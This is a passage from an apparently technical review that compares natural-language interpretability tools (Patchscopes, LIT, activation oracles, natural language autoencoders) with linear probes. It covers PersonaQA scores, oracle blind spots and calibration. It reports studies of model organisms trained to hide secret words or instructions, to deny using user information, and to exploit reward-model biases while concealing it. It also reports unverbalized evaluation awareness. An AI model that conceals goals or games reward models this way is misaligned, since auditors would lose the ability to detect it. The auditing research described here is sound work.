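They fitted one probe per attribute, on the last token's activation at layer 15 for "My name is x". Each was a multinomial logistic regression with an elastic-net penalty, which adds a cost for the weights to the usual cross-entropy loss:

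loss = Σ −log p(correct label) + λ × (0.5 × Σ|w| + 0.5 × Σw²)

The first sum runs over the 160 people in the training set, and the other two run over the probe's weights. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute values push unhelpful weights to exactly zero, and the squares keep the remaining weights small. Li and colleagues ran the fitting procedure for only five iterations, which may be too few for a probe with 4,096 inputs to reach its best fit. A more thorough search could therefore find more information in the same activations.

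These are the accuracies on the 40 test people in the 2025 versions, along with how often the target model could complete the same kind of fact when prompted with words such as "likes to":

| Attribute | Target model's own recall | Patchscopes | LIT | Linear probe | Probe's correct answers out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 7 |
| Food | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 15 |
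| Drink | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 12 |
| Music genre | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 8 |
| Sport | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Board game | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 8 |

The probe was right 60 times out of 240, or 25 percent, while guessing among ten equally common labels would be right 10 percent of the time. Li and colleagues took this as proof that the activations encoded the attributes. They wrote that simple probes "can more easily extract information about the target LLM" than verbalizers can.

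The probe recovered the sport of only 25 percent of people, which is modest even taken at face value, because the target could name nearly everyone's sport when prompted for it. Either the model hadn't retrieved most of the sports by layer 15 when processing "My name is x", or the probe had too little training to find them. For country, however, the target could complete only 20 percent of the answers, so its activations held little country information to recover.

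LIT's scores of zero are strange because random guessing would almost certainly have done better. Before its LatentQA training, this verbalizer could complete 97 percent of the sports and 93 percent of the foods of the people it had been trained on, so it had learned the vocabulary well. If it had named one of ten labels at random each time, it would have been right about 24 times out of 240, and the chance of getting none right would be 0.9^240, or about one in a hundred billion.

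Guessing among the invented labels should have scored about 10 percent even without access to the activations, so LIT, which scored zero, can't have been doing that. It may have gone back to answering with real sports and foods after its LatentQA training, or something may have gone wrong in the evaluation. In either case, the zeros would be poor evidence about what LIT could get from the activations.

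### The revised scores

The 2026 version replaces all the zeros in this comparison:

| Method | 2025 versions | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.00 on every attribute | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| LIT | 0.00 on every attribute | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| Linear probe | 0.18 to 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.38 |

On average, Patchscopes now scores 0.35, ahead of the probe's 0.25, and LIT scores 0.24, about level with the probe. Li and colleagues dropped the claim that probes extract the information more easily than verbalizers. The revision doesn't overturn the separate finding that ordinary verbalizers scored zero on the 72-person PersonaQA-Fantasy.

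The paper doesn't explain the change. One appendix mentions updated code and unstable Patchscopes scores. That might be relevant to Patchscopes, but it doesn't explain why LIT rose from zero. The revision also seems incomplete, because a caption in another appendix still says that verbalization scored zero in this experiment.

The conference listing has yet another title, *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. Its abstract is slightly more cautious than the 2025 version, stating that verbalizers "can succeed" on existing benchmarks without access to the target model, rather than that they do. Neither change affects the comparison with the probe.

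Li and colleagues no longer report that probes work where verbalizers fail, so citations of the paper for that claim are out of date. In the 2026 version, they make a different argument against verbalizers, based on where the verbalizers' correct answers come from.

### A target model that never learned the people

To find the source of the answers, Li and colleagues had the verbalizers read a target model that had never learned about the invented people. Its activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" could encode the name, but they couldn't encode an attribute that the model had never come across. If the verbalizers had been reading the attributes from the activations, their accuracy should have collapsed. These are the averages over the six attributes:

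| Method | Target that learned the people | Target that never did | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.35 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| LIT | 0.24 | 0.27 | −0.03 |

Both verbalizers did about as well when the target model had not been trained on the biographies. An ordinary Llama reading another ordinary Llama would not be expected to produce a word like "Zephyrball", so the invented words must have come from the verbalizers' own training. If Li and colleagues switched Patchscopes to a verbalizer trained on the biographies, it would have gained vocabulary it lacked in 2025, which could explain its higher scores in 2026.

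The test also includes the pair missing from the shuffled-names experiment. The last column is a more useful measure of access than either score because it estimates how much the target's knowledge adds to the verbalizer's accuracy, excluding what the verbalizer can do without that knowledge.

The test sets are too small to rule out a small true difference. If each average rests on 240 independent answers, the difference is uncertain by about 8 or 9 points either way. The target's knowledge is therefore unlikely to have contributed much, but it could have added up to about 7 points to Patchscopes' accuracy and 5 to LIT's.

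LIT and the probe have nearly the same accuracy, 0.24 and 0.25, but they could have reached it in very different ways. A method that finds the sport in the activation for 17 percent of people and picks one of ten labels at random for the rest will be right about 25 percent of the time. So will a method that ignores the activation and always names a sport that a quarter of the people like. Only the first method would become less accurate if the target model had never learned about the people. LIT behaved like the second method, and the paper reports no comparable control for the probe.

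### How guessing could produce these scores

Patchscopes' 32 attempts per question make guessing particularly effective. If each output named one of ten labels independently and at random, at least one would be right 97 percent of the time. Patchscopes scored much lower, probably because many outputs repeat each other or name no label.

Counting the distinct labels in a set of outputs is easier. If the 32 outputs for a person mention k of the ten labels, chosen independently of the person, the chance that they include the right one is k/10. An average of 3.5 distinct labels per person would give 0.35, which was Patchscopes' score, without any information from the target. A probe outputs exactly one label, so its chance level under the same conditions is 1/10. We therefore can't tell from scores of 0.35 for Patchscopes and 0.25 for a probe which of them recovered more information.

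LIT produces only one output per question, so any-layer scoring can't explain its score of 0.27 on a target that encoded none of the facts. LIT could have named more than one label within its 20 tokens. It could also have learned from its training texts which labels were common. If a quarter of the people like the same sport, a verbalizer that always names that sport will be right about a quarter of the time. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes similar behavior in an activation oracle, which gave the same few numbers as answers to different arithmetic problems.

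The names may also have helped. They are invented, but a language model wrote the data and could have given similar names similar attributes. LIT can recover the name from the activations, so if people with names like Thexyx tend to come from Lumina, a verbalizer trained on 160 people could learn this pattern and apply it to the other 40. Li and colleagues describe the assignment of attributes as arbitrary, so this explanation is less likely than guessing from label frequencies.

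Under any of these explanations, 10 percent is probably too low an estimate of the score possible without the target's knowledge, since LIT got 27 percent without it. A probe can also benefit from unequal label frequencies, because its constants can favor the most common label for everyone. Some of the probe's 25 percent, perhaps much of it, may come from this effect. LIT's 27 percent isn't an exact measure of what a probe could score without the target's knowledge, though, because a probe can't earn credit by naming two labels at once.

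### How much 40 people can show

Even with a known floor, 40 test people don't allow a precise estimate for any one attribute. If a method's true accuracy is p and it answers n independent questions, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.25 and n = 40, the standard error is 0.068. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 percentage points, to each side. The probe's score of 0.25 on sport is therefore compatible with a true accuracy from 12 to 38 percent. Its scores on the six attributes, which range from 0.18 to 0.38, are too close together to show which attributes the activations encode best.

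Pooling the six attributes gives 240 answers and narrows the interval to 5.5 points either way, or 19.5 to 30.5 percent. But that calculation treats the answers as independent, and they aren't quite. All six answers about a person come from the same activation. If the target model processed someone's name in an unusual way, all six probes could go wrong together. Let ρ be the average correlation between being right about one of a person's attributes and being right about another. The standard error then grows by this factor:

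√(1 + 5ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, the interval widens to about 8 points either way. If ρ were 1, each person would contribute only one independent result, and the interval would widen back to 13 points either way. Even then, its lower end would be 11.6 percent, just above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten equally common labels.

The result is much less secure if the floor is higher, which it could be. Li and colleagues describe the attributes as having "up to 10" labels, so some may have fewer, and an attribute with five equally common labels would have a floor of 20 percent. The floor would also be 20 percent if an attribute had ten labels and the most common one covered a fifth of the people.

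With a floor of 20 percent for every attribute, guessing would yield 48 correct answers out of 240 on average. It would get at least 60, the probe's score, about 3 percent of the time if the answers were independent and about 10 percent of the time with ρ = 0.2. In the second case, most people wouldn't consider the score convincing evidence that the probe did better than guessing.

Food has the highest score of the six attributes, with 15 correct out of 40. If guesses were right 10 percent of the time, guessing would almost never score that high, and at 20 percent it would do so less than one time in a hundred. But with six attributes, the chance that at least one would score that high by luck is closer to one in twenty at the 20 percent rate.

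The activations probably encode some of the attributes, since the probe's accuracy is clearly above 10 percent and its fitting was far from exhaustive. The share of people with the most common label for each attribute determines how much of the 25 percent accuracy to credit to the activations. Counting those labels would therefore be more informative than measuring the accuracy more precisely.

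## Activation oracles that fail to report a decodable concept

LIT learned from one fairly narrow dataset, so its poor results on PersonaQA might only show that it needed better training. Activation oracles are the main test of that idea. In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples from several kinds of task and reported that the oracles could answer questions unlike any in their training. In 2026, other researchers found that an oracle can fail to name a concept that the activations appear to encode, and that the choice of model it learns from can cause this failure.

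### How an oracle learns to read activations

An oracle starts as a copy of the target model. For the open models, Karvonen and colleagues left the copy's original weights alone and trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to every layer. The training data had three parts:

- **Context prediction (600,000 examples).** The oracle receives activations from a passage of web text or chat and has to write the tokens that come just before or just after it.
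- **Classification (336,000 examples).** The oracle answers yes-or-no questions based on seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is negative.
- **System prompts (64,000 examples).** These come from the LatentQA dataset and ask about an assistant's instructions or persona.

Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much training data for it as they like. It also rewards the oracle for reconstructing nearby text, and *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes much of the text inversion in oracles' answers to this training.

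The prompt to the oracle gives the layer number, a row of question marks as placeholders and then the question. After the oracle's second layer, each activation v from the target is added to the oracle's own vector h at one placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The bars stand for a vector's length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so the activation (0, 20) is rescaled to length 5 and added, giving (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The activation (0, 2) would give the same result, so the oracle receives an activation's direction but not its length. LIT overwrites the placeholder's vector instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried overwriting at this layer, the vectors at the placeholders grew about 100,000-fold during training.

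The oracle is trained only on activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the unmodified target model. In the tests that follow, however, it has to read activations from fine-tuned models.

### Secrets and bad advice

The secret-word test uses 20 versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each hiding a different word. Karvonen and colleagues told each model to reveal its word, collected activations while it processed that instruction, and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

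In another test, Llama-3.3-70B followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier interpretability method, but plain prompting did better than both. The oracle also identified a user's gender correctly 97 percent of the time, although the target models had learned to use this information and deny having it.

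The last test covered behavior, using six models fine-tuned to give bad financial or medical advice or to encourage dangerous sports. The oracle received the difference between each model's activations and the original model's while both processed a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An AI agent then used the oracle's descriptions to infer the subject of the fine-tuning. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, which means it usually found the topic but failed to identify the advice as harmful. A specialized method that needed tuning for the task scored the same. Only one of the six models gave harmful answers outside its own topic, so a higher score may not have been possible.

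These are good results for a tool that nobody had adapted to the tasks. The prompts contained neither the secret words nor the users' genders, and Llama's prompt contained the hidden instruction only in encoded form. Using the oracle also takes only one question, while the earlier methods used pipelines of up to four steps. But the scores depend on choices that are hard to make in a real audit. A verbalizer trained only on the system-prompt data scored 4.4 percent on the secret words when given the whole prompt's activations, and 21.6 percent when given a single activation from the start of the assistant's turn. Training on the full mix raised the score by about as much. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't find out which token works best.

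The scores also depend on how the test model was made. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three odd habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often, but oracles still detected the habit far more easily in some models than in others. Models that had picked up the habit during a realistic rerun of their original training, or had learned it from another model's outputs, were among the hardest. We can therefore infer little from the 21 and 59 percent scores about a secret that a model acquired in ordinary training.

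### PersonaQA again, and comparisons with probes

Karvonen and colleagues also ran PersonaQA, using their own version of the shuffled dataset with 100 invented people. The oracle received every activation from the phrase "My name is" followed by the person's name. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5 percent without oracle training to about 14 percent with the full training mix. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35 percent, but all the training mixes did about equally well.

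They couldn't fit a probe for comparison because often only three to five people shared an attribute. Instead, they cite the 25 percent that Li and colleagues' probes achieved. That figure comes from a different model and different people, with at most ten labels to choose from, so it doesn't show that a probe would have beaten the oracle here. The PersonaQA results also don't include a target model that never learned about the people, a control that was very informative for LIT. Part of the rise from 5 to 14 percent could come from better guesses at common attributes.

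The target models' own knowledge was also unreliable. They correctly answered over 80 percent of open questions about the people, but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50 percent right. A low oracle score may therefore be partly due to information missing from the activations.

Bauer and colleagues compared oracles with probes more directly. They first improved the training recipe with better questions, text written by the target model, and activations from several layers at once. These changes raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.435 on their benchmark, where guessing scores zero. They then trained oracles further on individual tasks about models' reasoning, and these specialized oracles at best matched simple linear probes.

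### A blind spot for one word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle that learns from a particular model's activations reads that model especially poorly, contrary to what one might expect.

The target models are 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each fine-tuned to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. "Cooperative" models give hints without writing the word, while "strict" models learned to refuse attempts to extract it. For each word and style, one copy was trained only on the word game and another on an equal mix of the game and ordinary chat.

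The oracles all had the same training tasks and differed only in the model that supplied the activations. The base oracle was trained on activations from ordinary Qwen3-8B. Each of the others was trained on activations from one of the word-hiding models, so every target has one same-word oracle and several other-word oracles. Every oracle then read activations from layer 18 of 36, taken from the target's replies, and had to name the secret word.

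For cooperative models trained only on the game, the oracles named the exact word this often, in percent, averaged over the five words:

| What the target was doing | Base oracle | Other-word oracles | Same-word oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94 | 71 | 35 |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Thinking of the word without revealing it | 82 | 51 | 18 |
| Giving a fixed reply such as "I understand." | 68 | 4 | 0 |
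| Answering an unrelated question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On hints, training the oracle on any word-hiding model lowered its score by 23 points. Training it on a model that hid the same word lowered the score by another 36 points, and this second drop is the blind spot. The total drop was largest for "leaf", from 90 percent with the base oracle to 49 percent with oracles trained on models hiding other words and 14 percent with the oracle trained on the model hiding "leaf".

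Hints are an easy test because an oracle that reconstructs the hint can often guess the word. The fixed replies prevent this, since their text is the same whatever the secret is. The base oracle still scored 68 percent on them, which is strong evidence that oracles can read privileged information. Other-word oracles nearly failed on the same prompts, so the damage there is mostly general and not tied to one word.

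The blind spot is much smaller in other conditions. The three figures on hints are 78, 73 and 66 percent for cooperative models trained on a mix of game and chat, and 44, 39 and 37 percent for strict models trained only on the game.

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained a target to hide both "leaf" and "moon", and measured the probability that each oracle gave to each word. On hints, the base oracle gave "leaf" 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The leaf oracle gave "leaf" 0.011 and "moon" 0.239, while the moon oracle gave "leaf" 0.069 and "moon" 0.143. Compared with the base oracle, each oracle's probability fell proportionally more for its own word, although both words came from the same activations. The paper says the moon oracle gave "moon" a lower probability than "leaf", which these numbers contradict, but the comparison with the base oracle still supports a blind spot for each word.

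### Decodable, highly ranked and stated

When an oracle fails to name "leaf", the concept may have been missing from the activation, or it may have been lost before the oracle answered. Three measurements help distinguish these cases.

A concept is **decodable** if some trained reader, such as a probe, can predict it from the activations better than a proper baseline. It is **highly ranked** if it is among the oracle's most probable next words. It is **stated** if it appears in the oracle's answer.

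Suppose that, at the answer position, an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.40, "leaf" 0.35 and all other tokens 0.25 combined. "Leaf" ranks second out of more than 150,000 tokens. But if the oracle always writes its most probable token, it will write "secret" every time, and a test that scores only the text will mark every answer wrong. If the oracle instead samples from these probabilities, "leaf" will appear in about 35% of its answers.

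A decodable concept, such as "leaf", can also rank very low among the words the oracle might choose. The probe uses its own weights to find the concept in the activation, and these may be unrelated to the weights the oracle uses to choose words.

### Is the word in the target's activations?

Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the target models' activations, using the five words and "no secret" as labels. The probes were at least 98 percent accurate for every kind of prompt and every layer tested, compared with 17 percent by chance.

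They warn that the probe may have recognized which model produced the activations instead of detecting the concept. They split the activations at random into training and test sets, so both sets included activations from each of the 20 fine-tuned models. A probe could have learned to identify each model by its quirks from fine-tuning and matched it to its word. The probe was nearly perfect even when the target model was working out 15 times 27, which is easier to explain by a model's general signature than by a representation of leaves.

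Probes trained on one group of models, such as cooperative ones, also worked well on others, such as strict ones, so they probably did not just recognize individual models. This is only a partial check, because models that hide the same word also share many training conversations and could have more in common than the word.

The logit lens provides evidence without a fitted classifier. Bersia and Gaintseva subtracted the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and converted the difference into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. For cooperative models trained only on the game, "leaf", "moon" and "wave" all ranked in the top ten on hints, while a shuffled word would typically rank around 78,000th. "Book" ranked only about 1,000th. With the fixed replies, "book" ranked no better than a shuffled word, yet the base oracle named it 98 percent of the time. The logit lens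 can evidently miss a concept that another method detects.

The base oracle's success is the simplest evidence that the activations contained the word. It read the same activations as the same-word oracle and usually got the word right, so missing information can't explain all of the same-word oracle's failures.

### Where the oracle loses it

The same-word oracle might fail to extract the word from the activation, or it might extract the word but not write it. Bersia and Gaintseva give three arguments for the second explanation.

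On hints, probes fitted to the oracles' own activations at layer 33 identified the target's word about 93 percent of the time in the same-word oracles and 94 percent in the base oracle, where chance is 20 percent. Those figures cover all five words, but even if every error in the leaf oracle had been on "leaf", the probe would still have identified that word about two times in three.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The probes have the same problem with random splits, and they also use an average over the tokens of the oracle's written answer. If the leaf oracle tends to write "tree" when it reads the leaf model, a probe can learn to predict "leaf" from "tree". Such near misses were common. On hints, a language model judged 51 percent of same-word answers to be right or close, while 35 percent were exactly right. The probes were most accurate at layer 4, at about 98 percent, but according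 to the paper's appendix, the injection is at layer 18. If so, almost nothing about the target could have reached layer 4 except through words the oracle had already written. A probe on the token just before the answer would avoid this problem.

The logit lens gives clearer evidence of a change in ranking. For hints from cooperative leaf models, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 at layer 33 of the base oracle, 68 in the moon oracle and 8,788 in the leaf oracle. To follow the loss through the layers, Bersia and Gaintseva compared the word's rank in a fine-tuned model's oracle with its rank in the base oracle:

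Δ = log₁₀(rank in the oracle / rank in the base oracle)

For the leaf oracle at layer 33, Δ is log₁₀(8,788/3), or about 3.5, so the word ranks roughly 3,000 times lower. Across the oracles, Δ was small in early layers and grew sharply in late ones, as expected if the word is lost on the way to the output.

The third piece of evidence comes from removing the oracle's LoRA update from six layers at a time, leaving ordinary Qwen3-8B in those layers, and measuring the probability of the secret word on hints. Removing the update from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability for all five same-word oracles. For "flag" it rose from 0.25 to 0.73, close to the base oracle's 0.76. For "leaf" it rose from 0.14 to 0.29, still far below the base oracle's 0.63. Removing the update from the first six layers reduced the probability to zero, probably because the oracle could no longer do the task.

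This shows that the oracle can do better with the same activations when part of its training update is removed, so at least some of the information was reaching it. It doesn't show that those layers suppress one word in particular. If they did, removing the update would help less when the oracle reads other words, but the experiment covered only the matching pairs.

### Why training could create the blind spot

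In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues reported the same effect in versions of Gemma-2-9B that hide words and in small OLMo models with odd habits. An oracle trained on a model with a preference for Italian food was poor at detecting that preference, even in models that had acquired it by a different method. It detected another habit, a fixation on submarines, about as well as an oracle trained on a normal model did.

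They suggest a simple cause. An activation can be roughly divided into a part that is always there and a part that depends on the prompt:

activation = constant part + prompt-dependent part

The correct answers in an oracle's training are about the prompt, so the oracle learns to ignore whatever in the activations stays the same from prompt to prompt. If the model that supplies the activations always has a trace of "leaf" in them, and no correct answer ever mentions leaves, then ignoring "leaf" is correct during training, and the oracle keeps ignoring it when someone asks for the secret word.

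Fornasiere and colleagues call this speculation, but it fits a pattern in Bersia and Gaintseva's figures. The blind spot is largest in cooperative models trained only on the game. In those models, the word leaves a trace even on unrelated questions, where the logit lens ranks "leaf" about 700th and "moon" about 350th. Cooperative models trained partly on chat have a much smaller blind spot, and both words rank below 20,000th on such questions. "Book" fits less well because it has a clear blind spot but no clear trace.

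The oracle may instead inherit the target's tendency to avoid writing the word. Fornasiere and colleagues did build each oracle on top of the model with the habit. But a model that tends to bring up Italian food should, if anything, pass on that tendency, and their Italian-food oracle mentioned it too little. Bersia and Gaintseva describe their oracles as adapters on ordinary Qwen3-8B, which would rule out inheritance, but elsewhere they call the oracle a copy of the target model.

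The original oracles avoided this problem because they were trained on a model without the secret. But if an unwanted behavior develops during pretraining, or gradually over several later stages, there may be no earlier version without it to train an oracle on. And if one oracle is reused for many audits, any unwanted behavior its source model already had could go unnoticed in all of them.

### How far to trust an answer

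An oracle's answer usually comes as a plain sentence with no sign of doubt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess when they have little to go on, because nothing in the training teaches them to express uncertainty. Users need a confidence score that is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error:

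ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The n answers go into bins by confidence, with n_b answers in bin b. The formula averages the gap between accuracy and confidence across bins, weighted by n_b. An oracle that is always 100 percent confident but right 22 percent of the time has a calibration error of 0.78.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked a Gemma oracle to write its confidence as a number, and it wrote "100" almost every time. They tested four oracles on the secret-word task with 20 possible words, using 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. Without activations, no method could be right more than one time in twenty.

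They compared the written number with two alternatives. In one, the oracle answers the same question twenty times with some randomness, and the share of samples that give the most common answer is the confidence. In the other, the oracle doesn't write freely at all. They compute the probability it gives to each of the 20 words and take the highest. The AUROC columns show how well each kind of confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

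| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, 20-word list | AUROC, written number | AUROC, agreement of samples | AUROC, 20-word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Restricting answers to the list of 20 words raised accuracy for all four oracles and more than doubled it for two. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret" or "password", or nothing, and in a third to a half of those cases it still got the right word when restricted to the list. It often ranked the right word above the other candidates but stated a generic word instead. With the list, at least 90 percent of the more confident half of each oracle's answers were correct.

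Yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen oracles often answer "No" regardless of the question. When they asked whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, the same as guessing. But the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83, so the scores contained considerable information about sycophancy that the answers didn't reveal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) likewise compares an oracle's scores for "evaluation" and "deployment". It asks the question with the two words in both orders to cancel any preference for the one mentioned last.

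Without a list of answers, agreement between samples is the best available guide to accuracy. Bauer and colleagues accepted a guess at the secret word only if at least eight of ten samples agreed on it. This raised accuracy from 47 to 94 percent but left an answer in only 19 percent of cases. Open-ended descriptions are harder to filter, because two vague answers can agree without being informative. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that requests for detail produced confident but made-up answers.

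Agreement between samples is unlikely to expose a blind spot, though. In Bersia and Gaintseva's example, when the leaf oracle read hints from the leaf model, its most probable token had an average probability of 0.86, while "leaf" had 0.28. An oracle that gives a wrong word such a high probability will repeat it in most samples. A list of candidates may not help either. In the model that hid both "leaf" and "moon", the leaf oracle favored "moon" by more than twenty to one, so an auditor who took the top candidate would have missed "leaf".

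## Natural language autoencoders compared with probes on the same activations

Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, whereas a natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains without questions or answers. Its verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt activation more accurate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues presented the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and used it to audit Anthropic's models before release. Later that year, other researchers ran NLAs and linear probes on the same activations and found facts that the probes recovered but the NLA descriptions mostly left out.

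### Training on reconstruction error

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the target model. It is prompted to describe a vector, and the activation replaces one token in the prompt. The readout is a few short paragraphs, up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It processes the readout, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

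Let h be the original activation, z the readout and R(z) the reconstructor's estimate. Training lowers the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

The average runs over activations from a large body of text and over the readouts that the verbalizer samples for each one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, then report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

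FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

A plain copy of the target model has never received a middle-layer vector as input and writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions. This usually gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

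Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer samples several readouts for each activation, and training makes the ones with the lowest reconstruction error more probable. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the original activation more accurately from those readouts. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

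The objective doesn't require a readout to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

### A fact that earns almost no reward

Suppose an activation has three entries. The first is 3 or −3 depending on the topic of the conversation, the second is 1 or −1 depending on its tone, and the third is 0.1 or −0.1 depending on whether social pressure has changed the model's answer. All the values are equally common and independent, so the average activation is zero and the total variance is 9 + 1 + 0.01 = 10.01. If the reconstructor fills in zero for anything the readout doesn't mention, the scores are:

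| Readout mentions | Squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.01 | 0.000 |
| Topic | 1.01 | 0.899 |
| Topic and influence | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| Topic and tone | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| All three | 0.00 | 1.000 |

Adding the tone to a readout about the topic raises the FVE by 0.1, while adding the influence raises it by 0.001. A verbalizer with a limited number of tokens will therefore learn to use them for tone rather than influence.

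A probe for influence can be right every time using only the sign of the third entry. If unrelated factors added noise to that entry with a standard deviation of 0.05, the probe would still be right about 98 percent of the time, and the reward for mentioning influence would hardly change. The reward depends on the fact's share of the total variance, while the probe's accuracy depends on how far the fact moves the activation compared with everything else that moves it along the same direction.

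The example also shows how false claims can persist through training. If the reconstructor treats a false claim about influence as true, the squared error is 0.04, which lowers FVE by 0.004 compared with a true claim. But if the verbalizer's claims about influence are right only half the time, the reconstructor minimizes error by ignoring them, so a false claim doesn't lower FVE.

In real activations, mentioning a fact that accounts for little of the activation can improve the reconstruction more than its size suggests, if it helps the reconstructor infer other parts of the activation. A probe with a heavy penalty on large weights could also miss a small entry unless the researcher first rescales the entries.

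### Audits that start without a question

The best argument for NLAs is that an auditor can use one before knowing what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. The language appeared in the readouts long before the model switched to it, and in the Russian case before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. A probe for "the user is secretly Russian" would probably have worked too, but no one had a reason to train one.

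A more controlled test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Anthropic researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to work out the cause of the odd behavior. Agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could do so without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a large set of learned features, didn't help.

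The NLA's own training text contained nothing about the invented study. However, its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already held what Haiku had learned from the documents. As with the verbalizers in PersonaQA, some of the knowledge in the readouts may have come from the verbalizer rather than the activations. This matters to anyone using the result as evidence of privileged information, though little to an auditor who only wants the answer. The result also depended on the layer. NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model named individual biases but never the general idea of exploiting a reward model.

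The third line of evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took readouts at 50 random tokens of each reply from Opus 4.6 and flagged the reply if any readout referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5 percent of replies on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The flagging rate fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic, and it changed as expected when they pushed the activations toward or away from a "this is a test" direction.

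*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reads these results as showing that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment, a weaker claim than saying the model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves advise against using the rate to measure how strongly the model suspects a test, and note that a linear probe might detect the same thing. The result also may not carry over to small models. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and found signs of evaluation awareness in under 5 percent of cases, even though the samples came from well-known benchmarks.

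In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was more accurate with NLA readouts than with the text itself under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, so the readouts beat an input-only baseline. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the clues and Qwen was poor at using them when asked.

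### False claims in the readouts

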